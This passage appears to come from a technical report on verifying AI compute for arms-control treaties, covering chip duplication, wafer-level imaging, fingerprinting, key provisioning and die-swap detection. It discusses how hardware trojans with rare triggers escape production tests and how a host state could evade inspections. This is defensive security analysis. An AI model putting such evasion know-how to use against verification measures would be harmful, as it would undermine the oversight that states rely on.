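Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks rivals should avoid needing this oversight at all. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* recommends that researchers give very low priority to general-purpose processors and AI chips that two rival states could both trust. In this scheme, a state never trusts an information-processing chip made abroad, even after inspecting it. Inspectors focus on simpler things, such as who enters the data centre, how the cables run, and who made each device.

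Cankaya mainly argues that nobody can prove the absence of a hidden function, and cites the history of nuclear arms control as evidence. Researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for checking warheads, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely minimal chips. Sugawara and colleagues made doping trojans visible in 2014, so Cankaya's claim that these are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope is out of date. The nuclear record is harder to dismiss, and the example chip, which has its own processor, is much more complex than those minimal chips.

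*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes how part of the job could be done with each state relying on its own processors instead of a shared chip. A device placed where a data centre connects to the outside world rewrites the parts of each message that could hide a signal, evens out the timing, and hashes the contents. The hashes go to the inspecting state by optical fibre. A splitter, which both states can inspect because it is little more than two glass fibres fused together, sends an identical copy to the host state. The host state recomputes the hashes from its own data to confirm that nothing else has leaked out.

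The design works only if guards and sensors ensure that no other link leaves the building. It would catch the results of secret work on their way out, but would not directly prevent the work. Cankaya and colleagues had not built the device, though they expected a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The design also does not replace a chip that, like a flexHEG, has to control an AI processor directly.

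*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to check chip production, found that no single technique gives enough protection. Cankaya and colleagues cite this as a reason to avoid jointly trusted chips, although they accept that transparent design and supply chains would add a layer of defence. Ilhan and colleagues conclude instead that states should combine several techniques and apply the strictest ones to the most critical chips. The two positions are compatible in practice. A treaty should use a glass splitter and two sets of processors where they can do the job, and reserve expensive factory inspection for chips that have no such substitute.

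### One chip from each side

Another option is to use two chips for the same job. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc design and make its own security processor to a common specification. Every signal would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one chip would then be useless unless the other had a matching one. Countries outside the two blocs could rely on the pair as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie say that a rise in security costs from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's price, for example, might be bearable.

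Duplicating the example chip would remove the worst danger. Each chip would hold its own private key, and a reading would count only if both chips had signed it. The host state would gain nothing from leaking the key of the chip it had made, because it could not forge the other chip's signature. The two chips would have to compare readings rather than signatures, since different keys give different signatures.

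Two independent random number generators never produce the same numbers, so the chips usually create a shared one with a coin-flip protocol. Each chip generates a number and sends the other a hash of it. Only after both hashes have been exchanged do the chips reveal their numbers and combine them. Each number is fixed before the other is revealed, so the result is unpredictable as long as one of the two generators works properly.

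Duplication protects the accuracy of the report better than it protects the host state's secrets. The inspecting state's chip receives the same readings as its twin and could be designed to leak them, so the host state would have to control everything the chip transmits. The chip could also be designed to give different outputs from its twin, either to shut down servers or to send a signal through the pattern of faults. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree in advance on a maximum fault rate and investigate if it is exceeded.

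The two chips also need a comparator to check their outputs against each other, and Aarne and Petrie say that both sides must trust the enclosure around it. They suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. If the chips only report, the inspecting state can avoid the problem by receiving both signed readings and comparing them at home. A shared comparator is necessary only where the device has to block something on the spot, and it could be simple enough for both sides to examine completely.

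With duplicate chips, each state can manufacture at home, and no inspector has to live in a rival's factory. But each state must accept a rival's chip beside its servers, and a state with no suitable foundry would have to rely on an ally's.

### What the host state would object to

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes inspections of chip factories among its ten methods, and warns that states may see on-site inspections as intrusive and a threat to their privacy and sovereignty. Chip manufacturers have more specific reasons to object. Their process recipes took years to develop, and an inspector who knows enough to spot an anomalous recipe also knows enough to steal a valuable one. The cleanroom may also hold wafers and masks for other customers, who never agreed to a treaty inspection.

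American experience suggests that these objections would be serious even among friends. NDIA noted in 2017 that accreditation as a trusted foundry for the US military essentially required clearance for secret work, which ruled out most foreign plants. Various requirements had also deterred some domestic plants.

Hashed logs would ease the worry about recipes, since the inspecting state would see only the portions it asked for. Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral third-party authorities, which could examine sensitive data and report only a verdict. This would work if both states trusted the same third party, but the inspecting state would then depend on that party's competence. Other customers' products are easier to protect, because the plant could run treaty lots in blocks of time, clear the area first, and cover its screens.

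People shed particles, so contamination is a concern, but a manageable one. The air inside a carrier holds less than one particle per cubic foot, according to Learn Semis. Inspectors can leave the carriers shut and follow the same clothing rules as the staff. Plants already admit outsiders on these terms, including engineers from the companies that make the machines. The treaty should still fix the cleanliness rules in advance, because a host state could otherwise use a sudden contamination scare to make the inspectors leave.

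### A small line on an older process

A production line that made only verification chips would remove several of these objections. It would have no other customers to protect, and the recipes for a 15- or 20-year-old process are worth much less to a competitor. The machine lock would make more sense too, because no machine would have a legitimate reason to run anything outside a short list of recipes. A small line would also have far fewer machines to watch and search.

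The choice of process affects the number of lots, because the same chip is larger on an older process. If every part of the example chip grew in proportion to the process, the chip would cover about 86 square millimetres at 65 nanometres and 345 at 130. The table shows roughly how many lots 100,000 dies would take, before losses.

| Process | Wafer diameter | Dies per lot | Lots for 100,000 dies |
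|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nanometres | 300 mm | 100,000 | 1 |
| 65 nanometres | 300 mm | 19,000 | 6 |
| 130 nanometres | 200 mm | 1,700 | 59 |

Escorting six lots is feasible, but escorting 59 would be a much larger operation. A 65-nanometre line therefore looks like a reasonable compromise unless the designers can simplify the chip. The US trusted foundry programme has also accepted older technology in exchange for control. According to NDIA, its most advanced process in 2017 was 32 nanometres, and the best available outside GlobalFoundries' plants was 90.

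A small, state-run dedicated line has the disadvantage that the host state could staff it entirely with people chosen for their loyalty. A busy commercial factory has many people whom the state does not fully control, such as foreign staff and visiting engineers from equipment makers, and any of them might notice something odd and report it. The treaty could counter this disadvantage of a dedicated line by requiring that the equipment makers' own engineers, from countries acceptable to both sides, service its machines with an inspector present.

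## Imaging each layer on the production line

Substitute masks, extra masks and direct-write beams all leave their pattern on the wafer, where an inspector with a good enough microscope can compare it with the reference layout. The main drawback of this check is that it is slow, because a wafer is enormous compared with the shapes on it.

### The best moment to look

A layer is easiest to check just after the plant has etched it and removed the resist. Before etching, the pattern exists only in the resist, which the plant can wash off and print again. Etching makes the pattern permanent, and it stays exposed only briefly before the plant fills the etched gaps, polishes the wafer flat and starts the next layer. According to Leobandung's IBM patent *Secure semiconductor wafer inspection utilizing film thickness* (2022), checking a covered layer again is difficult or impossible because removing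 the layers above it would damage the wafer.

Inspectors can image copper wiring a second time. The plant etches trenches in the insulation, fills them with copper and polishes off the excess, which leaves the finished wires exposed. An image taken at this point also shows anything the plant added after the first image. But for implants, inspectors have to image the resist beforehand, because the ions leave no visible pattern.

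### What factories already measure

Factories inspect wafers to find out why chips fail, and they look at only as much of each wafer as they need to. At a few places, electron microscopes precisely measure the widths of lines, and other instruments measure overlay, which is how far one layer is out of line with the layer below. Factories also search a larger area for defects, mostly with optical machines that detect light reflected or scattered from the surface.

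Dillinger (2022), in *An Update on In-Line Wafer Inspection Technology*, reports figures from a talk by two Intel engineers. Optical machines record about 20 billion pixels a second, each 100 nanometres wide. At that rate a machine could cover a 300-millimetre wafer in six minutes, but each pixel is wider than two of the example chip's finest lines. Electron-beam machines record about 20 million pixels a second, each one nanometre wide. They show the shapes clearly, but they cover only 0.07 square millimetres in an hour, about a millionth of the wafer. The engineers allowed roughly an hour per wafer, and only for selected wafers.

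Newer electron-beam machines save time by skipping most of the chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Beyond Optical* describes one that uses the layout to jump between critical points, such as contacts, without scanning the space between them. In one wiring example, it needed to scan only 2.5 per cent of the area. This works for accidental defects, which do harm only where there is a circuit to break, but a trojan could sit in the empty space that the machine skips.

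The usual way of spotting defects is also unsuitable, because many machines compare each die with its neighbour and so miss a trojan present in both. The same comparison has this flaw on a mask. Inspectors therefore cannot rely on the plant's existing data, even if it has not been falsified, and need their own images and their own reference.

### IBM's inspection station

IBM has proposed adding a separate inspection station to the production line. *Inspection and Identification to Enable Secure Chip Processing* (Leobandung and Haensch, 2020) describes a scanning electron microscope that a third party controls and secures against tampering. After each major patterning step, the microscope images every die and compares the pattern with the original design. If an unexpected block of circuitry appears in the third layer, for example, the third party can remove the wafer before the plant starts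 the fourth.

*Secure Inspection And Marking Of Semiconductor Wafers For Trusted Manufacturing Thereof* (Leobandung, 2021) suggests putting the station in a restricted room at the plant or in a building nearby. The station can compare each layer with a simulated image of it or with a picture of the mask. For a treaty, the best reference would be the outline that the inspecting state has simulated from its own checked mask data, because the simulation already allows for rounded corners and shortened lines. When the station finds a mismatch, its operators could stop production, destroy the wafer or quarantine it. A treaty should require quarantine, since destroying the wafer would destroy the evidence.

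Leobandung presented IBM's programme, called Fabrication Using Inline Data for Security, at NIST's *Semiconductor Traceability and Provenance Workshop* on 27 January 2026. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026), the public record of the session, describes the method in two sentences as a non-destructive way to detect malicious tampering during fabrication. It gives no test results, and IBM does not appear to have published any elsewhere, so outsiders cannot tell how small a trojan the station would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm.

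False alarms should be manageable. The Intel engineers gave a target of about five to ten defects on a 300-millimetre wafer. If each of 40 layers added that many, a wafer would have 200 to 400 defects, or about one for every 10 to 20 example chips. The inspecting state could reject every die with an unexplained shape, without deciding which shapes were accidents, and still keep at least 90 per cent of the dies. Parties to a treaty could accept that loss more easily than a commercial customer could.

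### The swap problem

Even a perfect inspection of every layer does not prove that the inspected wafer is the one that leaves the plant. Suppose wafer A passes inspection at layer 10 and returns to the line, but the plant has a second wafer, B, with a trojan in layer 10. The plant prints layer 11 on B through the approved mask and sends B to the inspection station in A's place. Layer 11 passes inspection because it is correct, and it hides the trojan in the layer below.

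A wafer's engraved number doesn't prove which wafer was measured, because the foundry can copy it. *Secure wafer inspection and identification* (Lie, Leobandung and colleagues, 2021) adds that a customer has no effective way to confirm that a foundry's measurements all come from one wafer. It proposes identifying each wafer by its own small manufacturing errors.

No two wafers come out exactly alike, because each layer lands a few nanometres off target by an amount that varies from place to place, and feature sizes vary too. Lie and colleagues put small reference marks across the wafer at every layer, either between or inside the dies. After the plant etches a layer, the station measures how far its marks have shifted and rotated relative to the layer below. It also measures the marks' size by scatterometry, which calculates a pattern's dimensions from the light it scatters. The design keeps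 later layers from covering the marks, so the station can measure them again when the wafer returns with its next layer. If the two sets of measurements agree within the expected error, the station accepts it as the same wafer.

This could work because a different wafer is unlikely to match at every mark. If its chance of matching at any single mark is one in four, and the marks are independent, its chance of matching at all 40 is one in 4⁴⁰, or about one in 10²⁴. Real marks are not independent, because wafers that pass through the same scanner share many of its errors. False matches would therefore be more likely than this, and inspectors would have to measure how often they occur on ordinary lots before relying on the method.

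A plant may be able to forge the fingerprint, although Lie and colleagues call it virtually impossible to replicate. Scanners can adjust the position and rotation of individual exposures, so the host state could try to give wafer B the same alignment errors as A, though the scanner's random error would limit how closely they matched. Copying the small differences in size as well would be harder, so inspectors should measure both. They should also compare the wafers mark by mark. The patent suggests comparing the spread of values within groups of dies, such as the four quarters of the wafer, but two wafers can have similar spreads even when the individual values are in different places.

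Leobandung's 2022 patent adds the thickness of the films to the fingerprint. Small parts of each layer stay uncovered, and the station measures their thickness again later. The patent also points out that the plant could add a malicious feature to wafer A itself after the inspection, which no fingerprint would reveal because the wafer would still match its own. The remedy is to inspect each layer as late as possible and escort the wafer straight from the station to the machine that covers the layer.

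### Hidden marks and damaged memory

IBM's other methods mark the wafer deliberately. In the 2021 application, the station implants atoms of an inert gas such as helium or argon at secret spots on the wafer's back, 1 to 10 micrometres below the surface. A spot might cover one square micrometre. After fabrication, an inspector checks the recorded spots by secondary-ion mass spectrometry, which knocks atoms out of a surface and identifies them by mass. Leobandung assumes that each check takes ten minutes, so someone who did not know where to look would need more than a million years to search about 70 billion square micrometres.

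A swapped wafer would lack the marks made before the swap. But packaging plants usually grind the back of a wafer to make it thinner, which would remove the marks, so inspectors must check them before grinding. Helium moves easily through hot silicon, so the heating steps early in production might disperse it. Argon would probably be safer, but a trial would have to confirm that the marks survive.

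Leobandung and Haensch instead mark every die. They add a memory of up to 100 kilobytes that serves only to identify the die, and the third party damages perhaps 10 to 1,000 randomly chosen bits with an electron beam, an implant or laser heat. It can do this after every layer or every second layer. The damage is undetectable until the final electrical test. A tester then writes a known pattern to the memory, reads it back and compares the faulty bits with the recorded map. A few extra faults are normal, but missing or misplaced ones suggest a different die.

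This protects the wafer during fabrication but much less afterwards. Leobandung and Haensch argue that copying the marks would require taking the chip apart, which would create so many new defects that nobody could find the original ones. But anyone who can run the electrical test can read the map. A host state could finish a genuine wafer, read the faulty bits, and damage the same bits in a prepared substitute. Inspectors would therefore have to take custody of the wafers as soon as the last layer was complete, before the plant could test them.

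The host state would also object, because a machine that can damage chosen bits or implant chosen spots can sabotage a chip, and the inspecting state would be running it out of the host's sight. Natural fingerprints avoid this problem because they require only measuring instruments. They also need no secrets, so both states can watch the measurements and keep copies. For a treaty, they are the best of IBM's proposals, despite the missing test results.

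### Rebuilding the layout from factory images

The method in the University of Southern California patent would use the electron microscopes that factories already have for measuring line widths. Jacob and colleagues assemble images of each layer into a layout, which they compare with the design after reversing the optical correction. They also stack the layers into a three-dimensional picture so that an analyst can follow a connection from one layer to another. They expect no extra cost for processing the wafers, since foundries normally share such measurements with their customers.

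That expectation doesn't fit ordinary factory data well, because the plant measures only a tiny part of each wafer. Jacob and colleagues accept that full images would take much longer. They assume that a standard microscope images a 10 by 10 micrometre square each second, so a square centimetre would take 11.5 days. Using 91 beams would make this about 90 times faster. Taking coarse images and sharpening them with a neural network would make it another four times faster, and leaving a quarter of the area unscanned for another network to fill in would add a factor of 1.33. Together, these changes would make imaging 480 times faster, reducing the time to about 35 minutes per square centimetre.

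The last two savings are dangerous in a search for trojans. A neural network fills gaps with whatever is likely given its training images, so it would tend to draw trojan-free circuitry in areas that were never scanned. Sharpening is less risky because it starts from a real image, but it could still turn an unusual shape into a familiar one. The inspecting state should scan each die it checks in full, at a resolution that shows the shapes directly.

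Jacob and colleagues offer several ways to compare the images. The simplest is the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/mn) Σ [I(i, j) − K(i, j)]²

*I* and *K* are the brightness of the same pixel in the design image and the factory image, and the sum runs over all *m* × *n* pixels. An error above a set threshold, such as 0.1, suggests tampering. This works well for large changes but poorly for small ones. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a trojan that covers 2 square micrometres of a 100-square-micrometre image can raise the error by at most 0.02, so it would pass. Another method uses a neural network to list the logic cells in each image, then checks the list against the layout file. This should detect an added or substituted cell but could miss a change to the wiring. A better comparison would trace the outline of every shape and report each one that is missing, extra or out of place, however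 small.

### How long the imaging takes

The time to image an area once is

t = A / (p² × r × n)

where *A* is the area, *p* is the width of a pixel, *r* is the number of pixels each beam records per second and *n* is the number of beams. With 5-nanometre pixels and one beam recording 100 million of them a second, a die of 25 square millimetres takes about 2.8 hours and a 300-millimetre wafer takes 327 days. Both figures are for a single layer.

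Current microscopes use many beams. The German optics company ZEISS sells one with 91, the MultiSEM 706, which images a square centimetre in about three hours with 3.5-nanometre pixels. That is about 760 million pixels a second, or 8 million per beam. Semiconductor Engineering's *E-Beam's Role Grows For Finding IC Defects* quotes a factory manager's older estimate of nearly a week for the same area. ZEISS advertises the microscope for finding backdoors, though in chips whose inner layers someone has already exposed.

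The Dutch equipment maker ASML has a machine designed for production lines. It has 25 beams and works up to 15 times as fast as single-beam machines, according to ASML's *HMI eScan 1100*. ASML (2022) announced the first installation at a customer's plant in April 2022. The times in the table are for the example chip, a die of 16 square millimetres, and leave out loading and alignment. They are based on an assumed speed of 100 million pixels a second for the single-beam machine in ASML's comparison, which is probably generous.

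| Instrument | Pixel width | One die | The 48 dies of one exposure | Whole wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One electron beam | 5 nm | 1.8 hours | 3.6 days | 327 days |
| 25 beams | 5 nm | 7 minutes | 5.7 hours | 22 days |
| 91 beams | 3.5 nm | 29 minutes | 23 hours | 88 days |
| 91 beams | 5 nm | 14 minutes | 11 hours | 43 days |
| Optical machine | 100 nm | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds | 6 minutes |

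Imaging whole wafers this way at every layer is impractical. At 43 days a layer, one wafer would take almost five years, and more microscopes would not speed it up because a wafer can be in only one at a time. Long waits between steps also cause trouble in production. Semiconductor Engineering's *E-Beam Inspection Proves Essential For Advanced Nodes* quotes an industry executive who says that leading-edge plants allow a little less than two hours between steps. In that time, 91 beams could image about eight example dies.

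Imaging a sample of the dies is practical. The three treaty lots contain 75 wafers, so with 40 layers there are 3,000 inspections. One microscope with 91 beams and 5-nanometre pixels would take about 59 days to image two dies at each inspection, which fits within the 75 days of production. This gives 150 die images of every layer, enough to cover each of the 48 positions on a mask three times. Inspectors should choose the dies only after the plant has etched the layer, so that the plant cannot prepare clean ones for them.

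Such a sample would almost certainly expose a trojan from an altered mask used for every wafer, but would probably miss one confined to a few dies. If the host state altered 40 of the 300,000 dies, the chance of imaging any of them at a given layer would be about 2 per cent.

Optical inspection can help close this gap. Even at an hour per wafer, two machines could scan all 75 wafers at every layer. A trojan in a few dies makes them differ from their neighbours, and comparing adjacent dies reveals such differences. If the host state put the trojan in every die of one wafer, the optical comparison would miss it, but it should appear in both of the dies imaged from that wafer with electrons. Chipmakers already combine the methods in a similar way, using optical machines to flag suspicious places and electron beams to examine them.

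It is uncertain how small a trojan the optical machines would catch. They detect changes in scattered light without resolving the finest lines, and ordinary roughness also causes such changes. A block of added cells should be easy to detect. A single extra gate like A2 would be harder, and the states should test whether the machines can detect harmless planted changes of that size before relying on them.

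### What the images miss

Doping is the largest gap in layer-by-layer imaging. An image of the resist shows where the ions will go, but not which ions the machine implants, how many, or how deep. An ordinary microscope cannot see implanted atoms, which is also why IBM's marks stay hidden.

Inspectors have one opportunity to check doping on the production line without destroying the chip. Sugawara and colleagues found reversed doping by removing the wiring from finished chips and examining the contacts with voltage contrast. Every wafer is in nearly the same state during manufacture, after the plant has made the contacts and before it adds the first wires. Factories already use voltage contrast on the line to find broken contacts, and ASML's 25-beam machine supports it. Inspectors could compare each contact's brightness with the brightness expected from the layout, which should reveal gates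 with reversed doping. Dillinger quotes one of the Intel engineers as warning that the technique works only for specific layers and structures, so inspectors would first need to test it on deliberately altered cells.

Inspectors also learn little about depth and materials from images taken from above. A wire can have the correct outline but be too shallow, or contain impurities that make it wear out early. Scatterometry can measure the depth of test patterns, but the plant might treat a small critical area differently. Very small changes in width are hard to detect too, because a wire that is 3 nanometres too narrow differs by less than one 5-nanometre pixel. Software can detect such a change by averaging the position of an edge along its length, but the inspecting state must then distinguish it from normal variation between wafers.

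## Wafer sort, programming and packaging

Once the plant has finished the last layer, it can switch the chips on for the first time. Inspectors on site can then do more than at any earlier stage, because they can count the dies, power them up and test them without relying on the plant's machines. But the host state can now also compromise a chip without changing its layout, for example by copying a key or leaving a test port open.

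### How wafer sort works

A robot places the wafer under a card of fine needles, which touch the contact pads of one or more dies. The tester checks that every needle has good contact and that the die does not draw too much current, which would suggest a short circuit. It then tests the logic, memory and analog parts, and marks the die as a pass or a failure on a map of the wafer.

Most logic tests use scan chains, which are long chains formed by connecting the chip's registers in test mode. The tester shifts a pattern of bits into them, runs the chip for one clock cycle, and shifts the result out for comparison. Software derives the patterns from the netlist so that a wire stuck at 0 or 1 would change at least one result.

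The tester also blows fuses to repair the die, by replacing a faulty row of memory with a spare, and to tune it, by adjusting voltages and clocks that vary slightly from die to die. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, part of the documentation for an open-source security chip, gives a typical sequence. The tester unlocks the die, tests and tunes it, writes an identifying number into fuses, and can lock it again for transport. After packaging, another tester repeats the electrical tests before the chip gets its final settings, keys and software.

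### Why production tests rarely wake a trojan

McDerment writes in *Production test* that these tests are meant to confirm that each device functions and meets its specification. No test pattern targets an added circuit, because it is in neither the specification nor the netlist. In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) point out that attackers choose triggers that respond only to very rare combinations of inputs.

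Suppose the trigger is one of the 2ⁿ possible values of an *n*-bit input. The inspecting state tries ten million random inputs a second for ten seconds on each of the 300,000 example dies, with different inputs for each die, for a total of 3 × 10¹³ inputs. If every die carries the same trojan, the state needs to hit the trigger on only one of them.

| Trigger length | Possible inputs | Chance of a hit on one die | Chance of a hit on any die |
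|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 2.3% | Almost certain |
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 1 in 2.8 million | 10% |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in 184 billion | About 1 in 600,000 |

Each 16 bits added to the trigger takes perhaps twenty more gates and makes the search 65,536 times harder, so the inspecting state cannot overcome this by testing for longer. Even if a test activates the trojan, the tester must notice the effect, and a payload that leaks a key through the chip's power draw leaves every output correct. Other triggers activate only after a delay. A 48-bit counter that advances 100 million times a second takes 33 days to run out, while production tests last seconds.

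Scan tests are much better at finding changes that act all the time. They would probably have exposed the stuck registers in Becker and colleagues' altered random number generator if the design had included the usual test ports. The designers of a verification chip should include the random number generator in the scan chains and block access to them before the chip holds any secrets.

### Bringing a separate tester

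Rekhi and colleagues call testing a security-critical stage, because corrupt testing would let unchecked chips into circulation. The host state could rig its own tester to give any result it likes, so the inspecting state should bring its own tester, probe cards and test program. This is practical for three lots. If each die takes ten seconds, a tester that handles 16 dies at a time would finish in a little over two days.

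The host state could reasonably object that a machine that can blow fuses can also sabotage chips. Both sides could examine the test program beforehand, and the host state could run its own tests before and after.

A chip could also detect that it is under test and behave normally until the test ends, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Production tests are easy to recognise because they switch the chip into a special mode, apply the same patterns every time and finish within seconds of power-up. The inspecting state should therefore repeat its tests on packaged chips in their final settings, through the ordinary pins, with readings like those a real server would send. It could leave some chips running for weeks and recall others from the data centre without warning.

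These precautions work against a chip that checks for signs of a tester, but not against one triggered by a secret 64-bit number from the host state, because that chip can behave normally everywhere until it receives the number. To exclude such a trojan, inspectors need evidence about the silicon itself.

The inspecting state can at least run stricter tests on sample chips that will never enter service. It can load a known key into them and compare every signature they produce, bit for bit, with one from its own computer. Power and timing measurements are also more useful once there is a dissected chip to compare them with.

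### Who makes the keys

Rekhi and colleagues write that nobody can insert a hardware trojan during provisioning, the step that loads a chip's keys and other data. They are right about added circuits, but a stolen key would be as useful to the host state as a trojan.

Some commercial customers hand their keys to the chipmaker. Microchip's *Secure Provisioning of TrustCUSTOM* tells buyers of certain security chips to send the company their secrets, keys and certificates, which it then loads onto the chips. OpenTitan supports two methods that are more cautious. In the first, a secure machine on the factory floor generates the secrets and encrypts them for one particular chip. In the second, the chip generates its own secrets and exports only the public key.

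OpenTitan's design does not rely on the foundry or the packaging and test company to keep secrets, but it assumes that the two will not collude to defeat the check that distinguishes a genuine chip from an impostor. That assumption fails here because the host state controls both. Generating the key inside the chip is still better than loading it from outside, because a private key could be copied while it is being loaded.

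The CHIPS Alliance (2025), an industry group that develops open chip designs, discusses further weaknesses in its specification for Caliptra, a security block inside data-centre chips. Someone could load the same secret into several chips. Someone could also intercept a chip's request for a certificate (a signed statement that a public key belongs to a genuine chip) and substitute a different key. The inspecting state might then certify a key that existed only on a host state's computer. It can prevent this by reading each public key with its own tester while the needles touch the die.

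Duplicates in a complete list of public keys would also expose the weakest random number generators. If every private key came from one of 4.3 billion possible values, as it could with the 32-bit version of Becker and colleagues' trojan, 300,000 chips would produce about ten pairs of identical keys. With 64 unpredictable bits, there would almost certainly be no duplicates.

Making the keys jointly is a stronger protection. The chip would hash a random number of its own together with one from each state, and derive its private key from the result. Each state would enter its number from its own tester, so neither would know the other's. Even if the host state could predict the chip's number, it could not calculate the key.

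Caliptra has a similar feature for buyers who distrust the supply chain. After delivery, the owner can program up to 32 bytes of fresh random data into fuses. The chip uses this data to derive a new key, which someone who has stolen only the factory secret cannot work out. The CHIPS Alliance warns that the thief could still impersonate the chip while the owner registers the new key. Inspectors can avoid this by registering each chip in person, over a direct connection.

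Joint generation does not stop a trojan from leaking the finished key. It also does not protect the new random number that some common signature schemes need for every signature, and anyone who can predict that number can calculate the private key. The verification chip should use a scheme that calculates this number from the key and the message, which also allows the bit-for-bit comparison of signatures.

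The party that certifies the keys can be different from the party that loads them. Trippel, Munjal and colleagues describe an arrangement in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem* in which the manufacturer loads the secret and the buyer certifies the chip only after receiving it. Under a treaty, both states could certify each chip after their own checks and accept readings only from chips with both certificates.

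### Open ports and wrong fuses

Wafer sort requires test access, but leaving it open afterwards is dangerous because scan chains can expose the contents of the chip's registers. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes how fuses move a chip irreversibly through a series of states. In the test state, every test and debug function is open, but the hardware prevents certain root secrets from being stored. The production state closes these functions, and a further state reopens them so that the maker can examine a returned chip. Entering that further state erases the owner's stored data and changes the keys that the chip derives.

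A treaty chip should use OpenTitan's stricter production state, which permanently prevents the chip from being reopened. Otherwise, the host state could claim that a chip was faulty and ask to reopen it.

Caliptra borrows much of this scheme but is riskier, because it lets the holder of an authorised private key open debug access on a production chip (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*). Fuses store the matching public keys, or data for checking them, in eight slots. If the host state secretly filled one slot with its own key, the chip's layout would show nothing wrong and the debug port would appear locked to everyone else. OpenTitan allows no debugging on production chips because an outsider could take over the chip without its processor detecting it. Verification chips should follow OpenTitan, even though faults would be harder to diagnose.

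The inspecting state should read back every fuse that does not hold a secret. Most should be the same on every chip, but repair and tuning settings legitimately differ. The host state could exploit this, for example by tuning a voltage alarm so that it never goes off. Checking that the setting is within an agreed range helps, but lowering the voltage to see whether the alarm goes off is a better test.

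The NSA's 2023 guide to level 2 assurance for field-programmable gate arrays recommends comparing a memory device's entire contents with the approved version, including addresses that should be unused, and filling the unused space so nobody can hide anything there. It also suggests testing that the chip rejects wrong keys. Once everything is correct, the tester can lock the fuses. In Caliptra, writing a checksum over a group of fuses prevents further changes to that group, apart from erasing some of its fuses when the chip is scrapped.

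Reading fuses electronically relies on the chip's own circuits, and a trojan could make those circuits return the expected values. Inspectors could directly check a few chips by imaging the stored bits with the method Zonenberg and colleagues used, but this would destroy the chips.

### Counting the rejects

If a tenth of the dies fail, the three lots will produce about 30,000 rejects. The plant could label good dies as failures and keep them to practise attacks on. It could also hide altered dies among the rejects, where they would escape further testing, and return them to the supply at packaging.

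Inspectors can account for every die by counting, because each wafer has a fixed number of positions. The passes and failures must add up to that number, and the inspectors' own tester can confirm which dies really failed. After sawing, the dies stay in their original positions on a sheet of sticky tape, so an empty space is easy to see. The inspectors should keep the rejects under seal, then grind them up with both states present.

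OpenTitan has a scrap state that permanently disables a die, and Caliptra's version also erases the secrets in its fuses. This is a useful addition to physical destruction, but a defective die may not respond to the command, and the intact silicon could still help someone study the chip. Physically destroying the die is cheap and leaves less room for dispute about whether it has been disabled.

Counting dies cannot reveal a one-for-one swap with dies from wafers that the inspectors never saw. The host state could make another lot at a different plant and bring in a handful of dies, each only four millimetres wide. Inspectors therefore also need a way to recognise each die.

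### Swapping a die at packaging

At the assembly house, a robot lifts each good die off the tape and fixes it in a package. Machines then connect the die to the pins and seal it, usually in plastic. Swapping in a different die would take seconds, and afterwards nobody could see which die was inside. Programmers call this kind of problem the gap between time of check and time of use. A speaker at 36C3, a 2019 hacker conference, gave the example of an attacker who changes a downloaded file on disk after the user has checked it but before the computer loads it. The speaker recommended checking as close as possible to the moment of use.

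In OpenTitan's usual sequence, the chip gets its keys only after packaging, which makes a swap easier to hide. For a treaty chip, it would be better to generate the key at wafer sort, while the wafer is still whole and its fingerprint links it to the earlier images. Inspectors would record each die's public key and its position on the wafer.

After packaging, inspectors would send each chip a new random number to sign and check the signature against their list of public keys. The NSA recommends this test for a device that has been outside its owner's control, and says the chip must have no function for reading out the private key. A substitute die would fail the test unless the host state had extracted the key from the original.

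The host state could still hide a second die in the package with the genuine one. The hidden die would pass the inspectors' random number to the genuine die, return the genuine die's signature, and tamper with other messages. An X-ray should show the extra die and its connections, particularly if the two states have agreed on a simple package with a single die. The inspecting state could also open a sample of packages to check.

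### Independent test sites

The NSA's guide requires people who did not do the assembly to verify it afterwards. If any of the work takes place at an outside facility, two independent teams must check it, because a single corrupt insider can belong to only one of them. But a host state can corrupt any number of its own teams, so under a treaty each state should have one team that answers to it.

Aarne and Petrie propose choosing the test site at random, which would make it harder still to hide altered chips. If the host state secretly controls one of five sites, a single altered chip has a one-in-five chance of going there, but the chance that ten altered chips all do is about one in ten million. A failed test at any other site could start an investigation of the whole batch.

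The draw should take place only after the packages are sealed, using a method that neither state can control. The NSA's shipping advice also applies here, which is to use hardened containers with numbered seals and list the seal numbers on every copy of the shipping document.

Random assignment protects against corrupt testers but does not improve the tests. Honest sites would catch an open debug port, a wrong fuse or an unlisted key, but all five sites would probably pass a chip containing a trojan with a 64-bit trigger.

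### Tracing chips after they leave

The wider chip industry is still working out how to trace its products. At NIST's workshop in January 2026, speakers from Google and Microsoft said that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic but cannot do so alone, according to Andersen and colleagues. Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi (2026), in *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST*, report that companies were willing to agree on standards but reluctant to expose proprietary data or give up their own systems, and had not agreed on who should pay. One group of participants aimed to agree on a minimum set of data within six months and test it over the following six.

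In May 2026, NIST expected to start work on a prototype within a couple of months and probably hold a workshop on its progress in spring 2027. A tracing system could help show where a chip was swapped between the packaging plant and the data centre, if the companies along the route kept honest records. Two states with one type of chip can take a simpler approach without waiting for the industry, by each keeping a copy of every chip's public key. At 64 bytes each, the keys of all 300,000 example chips would take up about 19 megabytes.

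## Taking finished chips apart and imaging them

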